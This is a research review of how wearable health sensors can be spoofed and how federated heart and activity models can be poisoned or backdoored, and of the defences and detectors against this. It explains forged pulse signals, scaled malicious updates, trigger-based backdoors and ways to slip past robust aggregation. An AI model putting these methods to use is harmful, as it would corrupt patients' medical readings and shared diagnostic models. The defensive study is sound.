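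Researchers played a tone at a Fitbit step counter for about 40 minutes. The motionless device recorded 2,100 steps and earned 21 points in a rewards scheme. In federated training, data from such a device could train a model to classify a motionless wearer as walking. A wearer would probably notice a loud tone from a speaker a few centimetres away, so an attacker could more easily target a tracker they own.

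Controlling a sensor inside a working product is harder than these bench tests suggest. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues point out that earlier attacks ignored the slow drift in a converter's sampling rate, and that few had effectively controlled sensors in real systems.

### Recent tests on pulse and muscle sensors

Most smartwatches measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). A light shines into the skin and a detector measures how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. Shining a false pulse at the detector often fails because about 82% of PPG sensors can subtract outside light. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore manipulated the sensor's own light. They placed a small liquid-crystal panel in front of the sensor and varied the panel's transparency to imitate blood flow.

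The researchers forged both normal rhythms and atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Up to 96.7% of the forgeries fooled a detection program the researchers had trained. The forgeries also fooled every commercial product they tested, including two smartwatches, a phone and a medical-grade pulse oximeter. The success rate was 90% for heart rate and 80% for heart-rate variability and atrial fibrillation. One smartwatch stored false warnings of atrial fibrillation and false records of a normal heart. Wang and colleagues conclude that commercial wearables have no way to verify that a pulse signal is real.

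The attack works only at very short range. On the three bare sensors, more than half of the attempts to imitate a particular person's pulse succeeded at distances of up to 1, 2 or 5 cm, depending on the sensor. The devices were mostly lying on a desk, although the panel is thin enough to fit between a watch and a wrist. The short range makes the method impractical against a ward full of patients, whereas an impostor on the radio link could reach many monitors at once. The method suits a dishonest participant much better, since they can take unlimited time with their own watch and don't need to break into the phone.

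*Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) studied an armband that recognises hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. Xie computed a small disturbance, 1 to 10% of the muscle signal's strength, tailored to mislead the neural network that reads the signal. With a one-milliwatt transmitter 1 metre away, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3%, and at 3 metres it recovered to more than 85%. Xie reports that these figures come from experiments on recorded gestures, so they are weaker evidence than a test on people wearing the armband.

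Xie's attacker needs full knowledge of the neural network. This is hard to obtain for most products but easy in federated learning, because the server sends the current model to every client it selects.

Physical tests from 2025 and 2026 on ECG or glucose sensors are hard to find. In *SoK*, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers on deliberate radio interference across all kinds of equipment and found many more attacks than defences. They warn that low-power electronics, which wearables depend on, are becoming more susceptible because lower operating voltages leave less room for noise.

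### Errors without an attacker

Movement is a common problem for optical sensors because it shifts the sensor against the skin and changes the amount of light that returns, sometimes in a rhythm close to the pulse, as when someone runs. It also made Wang and colleagues' forgeries less reliable: when they held the panel by hand instead of fixing it to a stand, the success rate of single attempts to imitate a person's pulse fell from 92.8% to 60.4%.

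A loose strap lets in outside light and weakens the pulse signal. *Reliable Physiological Monitoring on the Wrist Using Generative Deep Learning* (2025) uses a generative model, which can produce new data, to address poor contact. A phone that trained on signals repaired this way would learn partly from the repair model's guesses. Phones using the same repair model would also tend to inherit the same mistakes.

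Many watches check for a wrist so that they don't record data when nobody is wearing them. Wang and colleagues got past this check on both smartwatches they tested, so it doesn't guarantee that a reading came from a person.

The same body can produce a good signal on one sensor and a poor one on another. Wang and colleagues recorded fingertip pulses from 30 healthy volunteers with three sensor models. On one model, the signal-to-noise ratio was 6.65 decibels for women and 10.91 for men, a gap they attribute largely to weaker blood flow in women's fingertips. On another model, the ratios were almost identical, at 18.51 and 18.55. These ratios measure signal quality, not the error in the heart rate a watch calculates from the signal.

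Skin tone can matter in a similar way, because darker skin absorbs more of the green light that most watches use. The effect on the final reading depends on the brightness of the light and the software. All 30 of Wang and colleagues' volunteers were Asian, and a second data set added only six people, most of them European, so the study can't measure differences in accuracy between skin tones.

Labels can also introduce errors. Without a doctor's labels, a designer may train the model on the watch's output, such as "possible atrial fibrillation". If the watch's software misses a certain type of irregular beat, every phone will label that beat as normal, and the shared model will learn to miss it too. A forged pulse corrupts both the signal and its label, because the watch derives the label from the signal, so no one has to change the label deliberately.

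### From wrong readings to the shared model

Suppose $K$ clients hold equal amounts of data and a fraction $p$ of them have the same faulty sensor. The error in the average gradient is then roughly

$$p\,b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

where $b$ is the shift that the faulty sensor causes in a client's gradient and $e_k$ is client $k$'s random error. If the random errors are independent, centre on zero and have a typical size of $\sigma$, some push the average up and others push it down. Their combined effect shrinks to about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. The shared part, $p\,b$, stays the same however many clients join.

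In a simple example, ten phones together learn a single number, the typical resting heart rate, from equal numbers of readings. Every wearer's true rate averages 70 beats per minute, but four phones use the same miscalibrated sensor, which reads 10 beats too high. The model starts at 60, and in each round every phone moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of its own readings. In the first round, the six accurate phones return 61 and the other four return 62, so the server's average is 61.4 rather than the 61 that accurate sensors would give. The error grows over later rounds until the model settles at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74.

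The result is wrong for both groups, since heart rates seem to be 4 beats per minute below normal in people with accurate sensors and 6 above normal in people with faulty ones.

Suppose each phone's average also has an independent random error of about 10 beats, which is deliberately large. The table shows how the final model changes as the federation grows while 40% of its members still have the faulty sensor.

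| Number of clients | Typical effect of random error | Effect of shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 beats | 4 beats |
| 100 | 1.0 beat | 4 beats |
| 1,000 | 0.3 beats | 4 beats |
| 10,000 | 0.1 beats | 4 beats |

Robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme updates, may not remove the bias, because people's resting heart rates often differ by 10 beats per minute or more.

Random sensor error can bias a federated model even when the devices share no fault. Suppose a model predicts a health score $y$ as $w x$, where $x$ is how far a person's heart rate lies from the group's average. If the sensor adds random noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ and the model minimises half the squared error, the noise adds $w\,\sigma_x^2$ to the expected gradient, which shrinks $w$ towards zero. If true heart rates have a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 25, the model settles at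 100/125, or 80%, of the correct weight. Adding clients doesn't remove this bias, because the noise has the same effect on every phone.

In the physical experiments described above, Foo Kune, Trippel, Xie, Wang and their colleagues measured false readings, false records or wrong classifications, but none of them followed an injected signal through to a federated model. The calculations here show what a given error would do once it reached training, but not how often an attacker could produce it.

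### What checks and hardware can catch

A phone can check a signal's quality before training on it. Wang and colleagues' panel changes its transparency in small steps about 100 times a second, whereas blood flow changes smoothly. A detector that looked for these steps in the raw signal, sampled 500 times a second, was 99.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 81.9% after the usual noise filtering, which smoothed out the steps. The check therefore has to run before filtering, often on the watch itself, where faster sampling uses more energy. A better panel could also make the steps too small to detect. In *Towards a Real-Time Warning System for Detecting Inaccuracies in Photoplethysmography-Based Heart Rate*, Islambouli, Sareban and colleagues (2025) address ordinary errors by proposing warnings of inaccurate heart-rate readings as they occur.

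Rejecting poor signals can itself create bias. Suppose two groups of patients record equal numbers of heartbeats, and a quality check discards 40% from one group and 10% from the other. The first group's weight in the federated average then falls from 50% to 60/(60 + 90), or 40%. With the noisier of Wang and colleagues' sensors, the first group might well be women. A strict check may also discard genuine irregular heartbeats, which can look like noise and are often what the model needs to learn.

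Comparing two sensors gives stronger evidence than examining one. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) explains that a real change in the patient should appear in both the ECG and the optical pulse, whereas tampering with one signal leaves the other unchanged. Untampered signals may still disagree, because sensors differ in delay, sensitivity and noise. An attacker who controls both signals can also make them match, allowing for the short time a pulse takes to travel from the heart. The benchmark covers attackers who alter data in transit, but the same comparison could expose a physical attack on one sensor.

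A watch could make a similar comparison by itself. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) proposes checking the optical pulse against the tiny wrist movements that an accelerometer picks up with each heartbeat. It also proposes switching the sensor's lights in a random pattern, so that a forger can't know in advance which colour to imitate. The paper describes faking a live signal in several colours as far beyond the means of ordinary attackers. Wang and colleagues' cheap panel suggests that this is optimistic for a single colour, but the panel can't yet forge blood-oxygen readings, which require separate control of red and infrared light.

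Better hardware can weaken a false signal before it becomes data. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conductive material and cut interference by more than 40 decibels, even with large holes in the coating. An attacker would need 10,000 times more power to achieve the same effect. A low-pass filter reduced interference in microphones by a similar amount, and measuring the difference between two wires in a heart lead reduced it by 30 decibels. Filters can't block a false heartbeat sent at the heart's own frequencies without also removing the real one.

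Accelerometers need a better filter and an amplifier that can cope with strong vibration, or else sound-absorbing foam, which takes up space. For devices already in use, Trippel and colleagues tested software that takes two samples half a sound cycle apart. The false acceleration $a$ has opposite signs in the two samples, so it disappears from their average, while the true acceleration $s$ remains:

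$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s + a) + (s - a)\right] = s$$

This reduced false readings on the two sensors tested. It works only if the software controls when the converter takes its samples, and it doesn't stop attacks that overload the amplifier, to which 13 of the 20 models were vulnerable.

Shielding and filters don't correct the four sensors that read 10 beats per minute too high. To find that fault, someone has to compare the sensors with a trusted instrument, ideally on people with different skin tones, both at rest and moving. The organiser could also compare average readings between sensor models during training, but a difference might reflect who buys each model.

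## Simulations of poisoned training on heart and movement data

The laboratory tests ended with a false reading on a watch or monitor. Researchers use simulations to find out how corrupted data affect a trained model. They corrupt the data or updates of some simulated clients, train the model and count its mistakes. The researchers choose what share of clients are attackers, so the results measure how much damage a given share can do, not how likely that share is.

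### Three ways to poison an arrhythmia classifier

Take a network that sorts heartbeats into five types, including normal beats and premature ventricular beats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers. For each beat, the network computes five scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual loss function, the gradient for the score of type $c$ is

$$p_c - y_c$$

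where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to that type, and $y_c$ is 1 if the label names that type and 0 if it doesn't.

Label flipping changes only the label of a training example. If the network gives a ventricular beat a 0.7 probability of being ventricular, the correct label produces a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 for the ventricular score, so training raises that score. If an attacker relabels the beat as normal, the gradient becomes 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and training pushes the score down more than twice as strongly as the correct label would have pushed it up. The higher the probability the network gives the correct class, the larger the gradient from a wrong label.

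If a fraction $f$ of the ventricular beats have the wrong label and the network gives them all the same probability $p$, the average gradient is

$$(1-f)(p-1) + f\,p = p - (1-f)$$

This is zero when $p = 1 - f$. With 40% of the labels wrong, training settles at a probability of 0.6 for the correct type, so the network still chooses it, but with less confidence. In this idealised case the attacker must flip more than half of the labels to change the answer. Real networks can fail sooner because different types of beat can look alike, and because the attackers' copies of the model drift away from honest participants' copies before the server averages them.

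An attacker who controls the phone can manipulate the update without changing the data. Suppose five clients have equal influence and the attacker wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.20. If the other four clients return roughly 0.50, the attacker returns 0.50 + 5 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −1.00, and the average is (4 × 0.50 − 1.00)/5 = 0.20. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, tested four cruder manipulations: reversing the sign of the weights and enlarging them, setting every weight to the same large number, adding random noise, and training the model to increase its error.

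For a backdoor, the attacker copies some abnormal beats, adds a small ripple $\tau$ to each copy and labels the copies as normal. The attacker's phone then trains on these together with ordinary, correctly labelled beats, and so minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x \oplus \tau),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss, $x \oplus \tau$ is a beat with the ripple added, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, in this case "normal". The first sum keeps the network accurate on ordinary beats, and the second trains it to label beats with the ripple as "normal".

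*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) gives the two usual measures of a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of examples containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Suppose a network correctly classifies 890 of 1,000 ordinary beats but labels 190 of 200 abnormal beats as normal once the ripple is added. Its clean accuracy is 89% and the attack success rate is 95%.

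The attacker also has to get the ripple into a patient's live signal. Someone who can do this by impersonating the heart monitor over its radio link doesn't need a backdoor, because they could send a normal heartbeat instead. A backdoor is more useful if the wearer is the attacker, or if the trigger occurs naturally, such as the electrical noise of one model of sensor.

### Flipped labels on ECG data

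In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025) flipped labels in a system that combines federated learning with split learning. Each client runs only the first layers of the network, a main server runs the rest, and a second server averages the clients' layers. The clients send their labels to the main server, which uses them to calculate the error, so false labels corrupt the server's layers directly. Sending correct labels also reveals each patient's type of heartbeat to that server.

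The researchers took 26,490 heartbeats of five types from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. They used a random half for training and divided it equally among five clients, or about 2,650 beats each. They made one or two of the clients malicious (20% or 40%) and tried three strategies:

- In the untargeted attack, the malicious clients gave all their beats the same label, that of the type the model recognised best.
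- In the targeted attack, they relabelled only the best-recognised type, as the second-best.
- In the distance-based attack, they also relabelled one type, but chose the new label by finding the beat whose signal differed most from it.

The researchers also varied how many of the network's six layers ran on the client. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on the other half of the beats.

| Layers on the client | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
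|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 88.87% | 88.87% | 88.87% |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 86.99% | 88.23% | 87.99% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 33.87% | 83.19% | 76.67% |
| 3 | None | 88.89% | 88.89% | 88.89% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 75.00% | 87.42% | 79.77% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 26.50% | 82.62% | 75.46% |

With two layers on the client, one untargeted attacker lowered the model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and two lowered it by 55. (The paper gives the second drop as 61.89%, because it divides the 55 points by the original accuracy.) Even with two attackers, 60% of the labels for every type of beat were correct, so the idealised calculation above would not predict a collapse. The way the system trains and combines the layers probably made the damage worse, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla suggest that attackers can do more harm when they hold more layers, which fits the lower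 accuracy with three layers.

The targeted attacks look mild because overall accuracy averages the harm across all five beat types. With two attackers and two layers on the client, accuracy fell by 5.7 points. If the relabelled type made up a fifth of the test beats and accounted for the whole drop, the model would have missed an extra 28% of those beats. A targeted attack could therefore be worse for some patients than its position in the table suggests, and harder to notice.

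The same study ran the attacks on images of handwritten digits, with ten clients. When four of them made untargeted attacks, accuracy fell only from 96.46% to 89.86% with two layers on the client. The share of attackers was again 40%, so the share alone doesn't determine the damage. The two tests used different data, networks and numbers of clients, any of which could explain the difference in damage.

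The ECG test provides limited evidence about wearables for two reasons. Choosing training beats at random puts beats from the same patient in both the training and test halves, which makes the task easier than classifying a new patient's heartbeats. The clients were also equal batches of beats rather than individual patients. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla describe an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but the untargeted and targeted strategies depend on knowing which types of beat it classifies best. An attacker could estimate this only by testing the shared model or a similar one.

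### Wrong labels and hidden triggers in movement data

Activity recognition uses a phone's or watch's motion sensors to work out whether the wearer is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The label often comes from the wearer, who can easily give a wrong one.

In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) used recordings of six activities from 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48. They pooled the data instead of simulating federated clients, and randomly changed between 1% and 30% of the training labels. A small neural network was 94% accurate with clean labels, 77% with 5% flipped, 39% with 15% and 19% with 30%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 92% to 27% over the same range.

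These losses are surprisingly large. If an attacker randomly changes 30% of an activity's labels to one of five others, each wrong activity gets about 6% of the labels and the correct one keeps 70%. A model that learned the most common label for each kind of movement would still be right most of the time. Random flipping alone doesn't easily explain an accuracy of 19%, so the figures are a poor guide to how many false labels a wearable system can tolerate. Shahid's group later extended its attacks to federated training on wearables.

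More recent work adds backdoors to motion data. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, generate a trigger that varies instead of adding the same pattern to every recording. They report success on several data sets and types of classifier, with very small changes to the signal and no access to the model's internals. Their applications include systems that identify people by the way they walk, where the wearer would have a motive to use the backdoor, for example to pass as somebody else.

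An attack can also enter through synthetic data. Activity recordings are scarce, so developers sometimes add synthetic ones made by a diffusion model, a type of generator better known for making images. In *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) use such a generator to plant triggers and report that the attack works when 10% of the training data contain the backdoor. In a federation, a generator shared by many clients could give them all the same trigger, even if none of them were malicious.

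These two attacks alter signals in software. To use the trigger, a wearer would have to reproduce it with their body or interfere with the sensor, and normal variation in movement might spoil a small, precise pattern. Physical triggers work in image recognition, where a model can learn to react to a person's glasses or scarf. According to *Beyond Corner Patches*, researchers have hardly studied such triggers in federated systems that limit extreme updates.

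### Rules that limit extreme updates

A server can replace the ordinary average with robust aggregation. Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20 for one weight. The mean is −16/5 = −3.2, so one client has reversed the direction of training for that weight.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. In order, the updates are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker had sent −20 million.

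The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. After the server drops −20 and 1.1, the result is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.97. The server has to decide in advance how many values to remove, and in this case it discards an honest value, 1.1.

Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. *Byzantine-resilient decentralized online federated learning with Bandit feedback for IoV networks*, which applies the rule to connected vehicles, gives the score of update $x_j$ as

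$$s(j) = \sum_{k \in N_j} \lVert x_j - x_k \rVert^2$$

where $N_j$ contains the $m - B - 2$ updates nearest to $x_j$, $m$ is the number of updates and $B$ the number of attackers the server expects. The lowest score wins. With five updates and one expected attacker, the server adds the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours. Each update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −20 scores 436.81 + 441 = 877.81. Krum therefore chooses 1.0.

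Krum can fail badly if the attackers cooperate. Suppose the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −20 and −20, and Krum is correctly set to allow for two attackers. It then scores each update by its squared distance to only its nearest neighbour. The two false updates are identical, so each scores 0, while the honest ones score 0.01. Krum therefore chooses −20, whereas the median of the five is 0.9. Five clients are too few for Krum to withstand two attackers, and Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's worst case has the same numbers of clients and attackers.

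Trust-based weighting uses an outside reference. The server keeps a small data set that it trusts, computes its own update $g_0$ from it and gives client $k$ a weight according to how closely the directions of the two updates agree:

$$\text{trust}_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_k \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_k \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. In the best-known version, FLTrust, the server also scales every update to the length of its own update, so that no client gains influence by sending a larger one. If the server's update is 1.0, the update of −20 gets a trust score of zero. *Interpretable reputation driven asynchronous consensus vehicle networking federated learning architecture* describes FLTrust as withstanding high proportions of attackers, including ones who adapt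 to the defence. This protection depends on the quality of the server's data.

An attacker who knows the rule can also stay within the range of honest updates. Suppose three similar patients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers each send 0.9. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If the patients instead send 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, two attackers who each send 0.5 pull the median down to 0.5. An attacker can therefore move the model further without standing out when patients differ more from one another. The same vehicle-network paper cites carefully designed attacks that evade both Krum and the trimmed mean, and reports that distance-based rules work particularly poorly when clients' data differ.

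### When the outlier is a patient

Now replace the attacker's −20 with an honest update of 3.0 from a patient with a rare heart rhythm.

| Rule | Four ordinary updates and −20 | Four ordinary updates and 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Krum, one attacker expected | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The median of the four ordinary updates is also 1.0, so the fifth patient's update has no effect on the model, even though their phone has used battery power and sent information about their heart to the server. The server can't determine from the numbers alone that −20 was malicious and 3.0 was not.

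Even with more clients, a small group can have almost no effect on the median. If 500 of 10,000 patients have the rare rhythm and each sends 3.0 while the others send about 1.0, the mean is 1.1 and the median stays at about 1.0. The same can happen to any group much smaller than half, including people whose sensors fit badly or who move differently because of an illness.

The median can even cancel every patient's contribution. Suppose three patients have three different rhythms, and each patient's update raises a different weight by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. For every weight, the server receives one 1 and two 0s, so the median is 0 and the model doesn't change. The mean would raise each weight by a third. Real updates are rarely this simple, but the example helps explain why the median, the trimmed mean and versions of Krum become less effective when honest clients' data differ,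 as the survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* reports.

Trust-based weighting has a similar problem if the server's data lack the rare rhythm. Suppose the server's update for two weights is (1, 0), four ordinary patients send (1, 0.1) and the unusual patient sends (0.2, 3). Each ordinary patient gets a trust score of 0.995 and the unusual patient gets 0.067, so the unusual patient's share of the total is 1.6% instead of 20%. Adding recordings of the rare rhythm to the trusted data would help, but someone has to know which rhythms are missing.

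Privacy protection can also make an ordinary patient look unusual. In *Private, Fair and Secure Collaborative Learning Framework for Human Activity Recognition*, Lekssays, Carminati and Ferrari (2023) let each client choose how much random noise to add to its update under differential privacy. They warn that a defence may mistake a noisy update for an attack and exclude an honest client who wanted more privacy. For example, if the noise is typically about 2, an honest value of 1.0 can easily become 3.0. They propose selecting clients to keep out attackers while still giving honest clients who want more privacy fair access to the model, and they tested this on an activity data set.

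An organiser can also group patients by condition or sensor model and combine updates within each group, but attackers can dominate a smaller group more easily. Another option is to let each phone keep its own final layers. The patient with the rare rhythm then still gets a suitable model, but other patients with that rhythm gain nothing. In a federation of hospitals, the organiser can contact the hospital that sent the odd update and ask about its patients, but this is hardly practical with thousands of phones.

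### Detectors that look for poisoned data

A detector is meant to identify poisoned contributions before the server uses them. Raza and colleagues developed an early detector for wearable data that works without comparing clients with one another. The server first trains a reference network on trusted public data. It then trains a second model to recognise the network's normal behaviour from its inputs, the outputs of its last convolutional layer, and its predictions.

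When a client sends its weights, the server loads them into the reference network and runs public test examples through it. The second model marks each response as normal or abnormal. The server discards the update if the share of abnormal responses exceeds

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}} \rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the abnormal shares for the reference network on its own training and test data. For ECG, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 15% and the difference was 10 points, so the limit was 25%.

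The researchers simulated three clients, one of them an attacker, first on the MIT-BIH heart recordings and then on sensor data from 14 activities. The attacker used the four update manipulations and four kinds of data poisoning: random label flips, swapped labels, noisy signals, and noisy signals with flipped labels. The detector caught every attack and kept every honest update in both tests. In the ECG test, the attacker's updates produced 47.7% to 100% abnormal responses, compared with 9.7% to 22.1% for honest updates. In the activity test, where the limit was 30%, the attacker's updates produced at least 81.2% and honest updates at most 23.5%.

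However, one honest ECG client came within 3 points of being excluded, although its data were unusual only in having about half as many examples of one type of beat. A patient with a rhythm missing from the public data could easily be excluded. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit rare diseases and that it can miss small amounts of poisoning, which could add up if many attackers cooperated. The server must also inspect each client's update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

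Shahid and colleagues tried to repair the data instead. For each new recording, their program finds the nine most similar recordings in a trusted set and replaces the label with the most common label among them. This raised the neural network's accuracy from 39% to 91% with 15% of the labels flipped, and from 19% to 89% with 30% flipped. The method works well when new users resemble the trusted volunteers. If an older patient's slow, uneven walk looks more like a young volunteer climbing stairs than walking, the program will change a correct label to a wrong one. In federated training, the program would also have to run on the phone, and an attacker who controls the phone could switch it off.

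Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to general-purpose language models in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*. They sent GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini short stretches of motion data, each with an activity label, and asked whether the label fitted and what it should be. The data came from three public collections of phone and watch recordings, and the study did not simulate federated clients.

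Without any examples, GPT-3.5 found 90% of the false labels in one dataset but suggested the right replacement for only 20% of those it found. GPT-4 found all the false labels and corrected 97%. With three examples of each activity, all three models found and corrected every false label in all three datasets. Newer versions have since replaced these models and might need fewer examples.

The perfect detection scores are less impressive than they look because every label in the test was false, so a program that always answered "poisoned" would also score 100%. Without correct labels, the test couldn't measure how often the models would reject one by mistake. This false-alarm rate matters because correct labels for unusual patients could be rejected. A simple nearest-neighbour program also classified the activities in two of the three collections perfectly, although it had trained on 40,915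 samples per activity. A language model's main advantage is that it needs very few labelled examples.

Checking labels wouldn't expose a convincing false signal whose label matches it, such as the forged pulses that made a smartwatch record atrial fibrillation. The method also sends raw sensor data to an outside company, which defeats the purpose of keeping the data on the phone. Mithsara and colleagues list privacy, delay and communication overhead as drawbacks, and suggest investigating smaller language models that could run on or near the device.

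Newer federated detectors combine several signs of poisoning. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) take six measurements of each update, including its size, its similarity to the server's own update and to other clients' updates, and an estimate of how much it contributes to the model. A learned controller uses these measurements to set a trust level for each client. An unusual patient might therefore keep some influence if, for example, their update is far from the others but improves the model. The system was designed for brain scans from institutions, which each hold far more data than a watch does.

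*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) describes a system that screens updates for anomalies, combines the rest with a robust rule, and keeps a tamper-resistant log of updates and trust scores. The paper reports that screening and robust aggregation together greatly reduced the effect of five kinds of poisoning on breast cancer data. The log can't show whether an update was poisoned or just unusual, but an organiser could use it to find out later which clients the system had repeatedly excluded, and check whether they were attackers or patients.

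## How poisoning fares under realistic conditions

In the heart simulations, attackers controlled between 20% and 40% of the clients. A real organiser might pick a few phones at random from a much larger group, and attackers would probably control few of them. Some researchers therefore argue that the danger is smaller than published attacks suggest. Their argument is strongest for services with millions of phones, but medical studies are often much smaller, and many of the participants may wear the same product.

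### How often an attacker gets picked

Suppose a study has 100 phones, the server picks 10 at random in each round, and an attacker controls 5. The chance that a round includes none of the attacker's phones is

$$\frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88 \times 87 \times 86}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 0.584$$

The first fraction is the number of ways to pick 10 phones from the 95 honest ones, divided by the number of ways to pick 10 from all 100. The attacker therefore takes part in about 42% of rounds, but very rarely with several phones at once.

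| Compromised phones out of 100 | Average number picked per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | None |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 67% | 0.8% |

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do the reverse calculation in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They find that an attacker needs 71 of the 100 phones for at least four of the 10 picked to be malicious in 99% of rounds. They treat each pick as a separate draw with a 71% chance of selecting a compromised phone. If the server never picks the same phone twice in a round, the attacker needs 69.

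The choice of four makes sense because a well-known attack splits a backdoor's trigger among four clients. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the original image experiments included all the attackers in every round of repeated poisoning. If clients were selected at random, an attacker would need about 70 phones to recreate that condition. Planting a backdoor can take far fewer, since some of the attacks Chen and colleagues tested worked with 10 or fewer malicious clients.

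Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular phone five times running. An attacker with 5 phones has a 1.2% chance of getting at least one of them into all five given rounds, and an attacker with 10 has a 13% chance.

Random selection leaves an attacker's average influence unchanged. If all phones hold equal amounts of data, 5 compromised phones out of 100 supply 5% of the updates in the long run, whether the server uses every phone or picks 10 at random each round. When it picks 10, the attacker has no influence in 58% of rounds and supplies at least a tenth of the averaged update in the others. Rounds with only honest phones can remove a backdoor, but some backdoors last. Lian and colleagues cite an attack that, after 120 rounds without attackers, still worked on 57.8% to 99.5% of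 images with the trigger, depending on the data set.

The calculation also assumes that every phone is equally available. *Pod-wise Multimodal Federated Learning for Heterogeneous IoT* (2026) simulates more realistic schedules, in which some devices are online for 40 of every 60 rounds and others for 20 of every 40. An attacker can keep their phones online all the time. If only 45 of the 95 honest phones are online, the chance that a round includes at least one of the attacker's 5 phones rises from 42% to 69%.

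### Backdoors with uneven data and unreliable devices

Chen and colleagues tested six published backdoor attacks on a simulated federation of 100 clients, of which between 1 and 10 were malicious. The server picked 10 clients at random each round and used ordinary federated averaging with no defence. They gave clients different mixes of labels, made slower devices do less training, and dropped some updates from clients with poor connections. They compared the results with those from an ideal setting, in which most of the data sets were evenly mixed and all devices and connections were equally good.

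The experiments used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, none of which came from wearables. One of the tabular datasets, Texas100, contains 67,330 hospital discharge records with details such as diagnoses, age and length of stay. The experiments ran all six attacks on the image datasets and four on the text and tabular datasets.

Researchers usually report how often a backdoor works after the final round, which can be misleading if its success goes up and down. Chen and colleagues instead use the last tenth of the rounds, $R$, and calculate the average success and its spread:

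$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} a_t \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}(a_t - \text{BSA})^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$ and $|R|$ is the number of rounds in $R$. Suppose a backdoor works on 95%, 20%, 90%, 15% and 95% of abnormal heartbeats in the last five rounds. The usual measure gives 95%, but the average is 63% and the spread is 37 percentage points. If the attacker couldn't control which version of the model reached patients, the backdoor would be much less reliable than the final figure suggests. Chen and colleagues also track accuracy on ordinary examples over the same rounds, because a large drop could alert the organiser.

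In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the data sets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results varied widely:

- On the hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase stayed effective, while the other three did much worse at every number of attackers.
- On shopping records, the split-trigger attack reached a high success rate at one number of attackers, but accuracy on ordinary examples collapsed at the same point. Another attack, Replace, mostly failed.
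- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still worked well. The most worrying ones on text did little damage to ordinary accuracy.

Adding attackers didn't always strengthen an attack, and some attacks with high average success were unstable. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports similar instability in a different kind of federation, where participants hold different information about the same people. An attack could work with one set of random starting values and fail with another.

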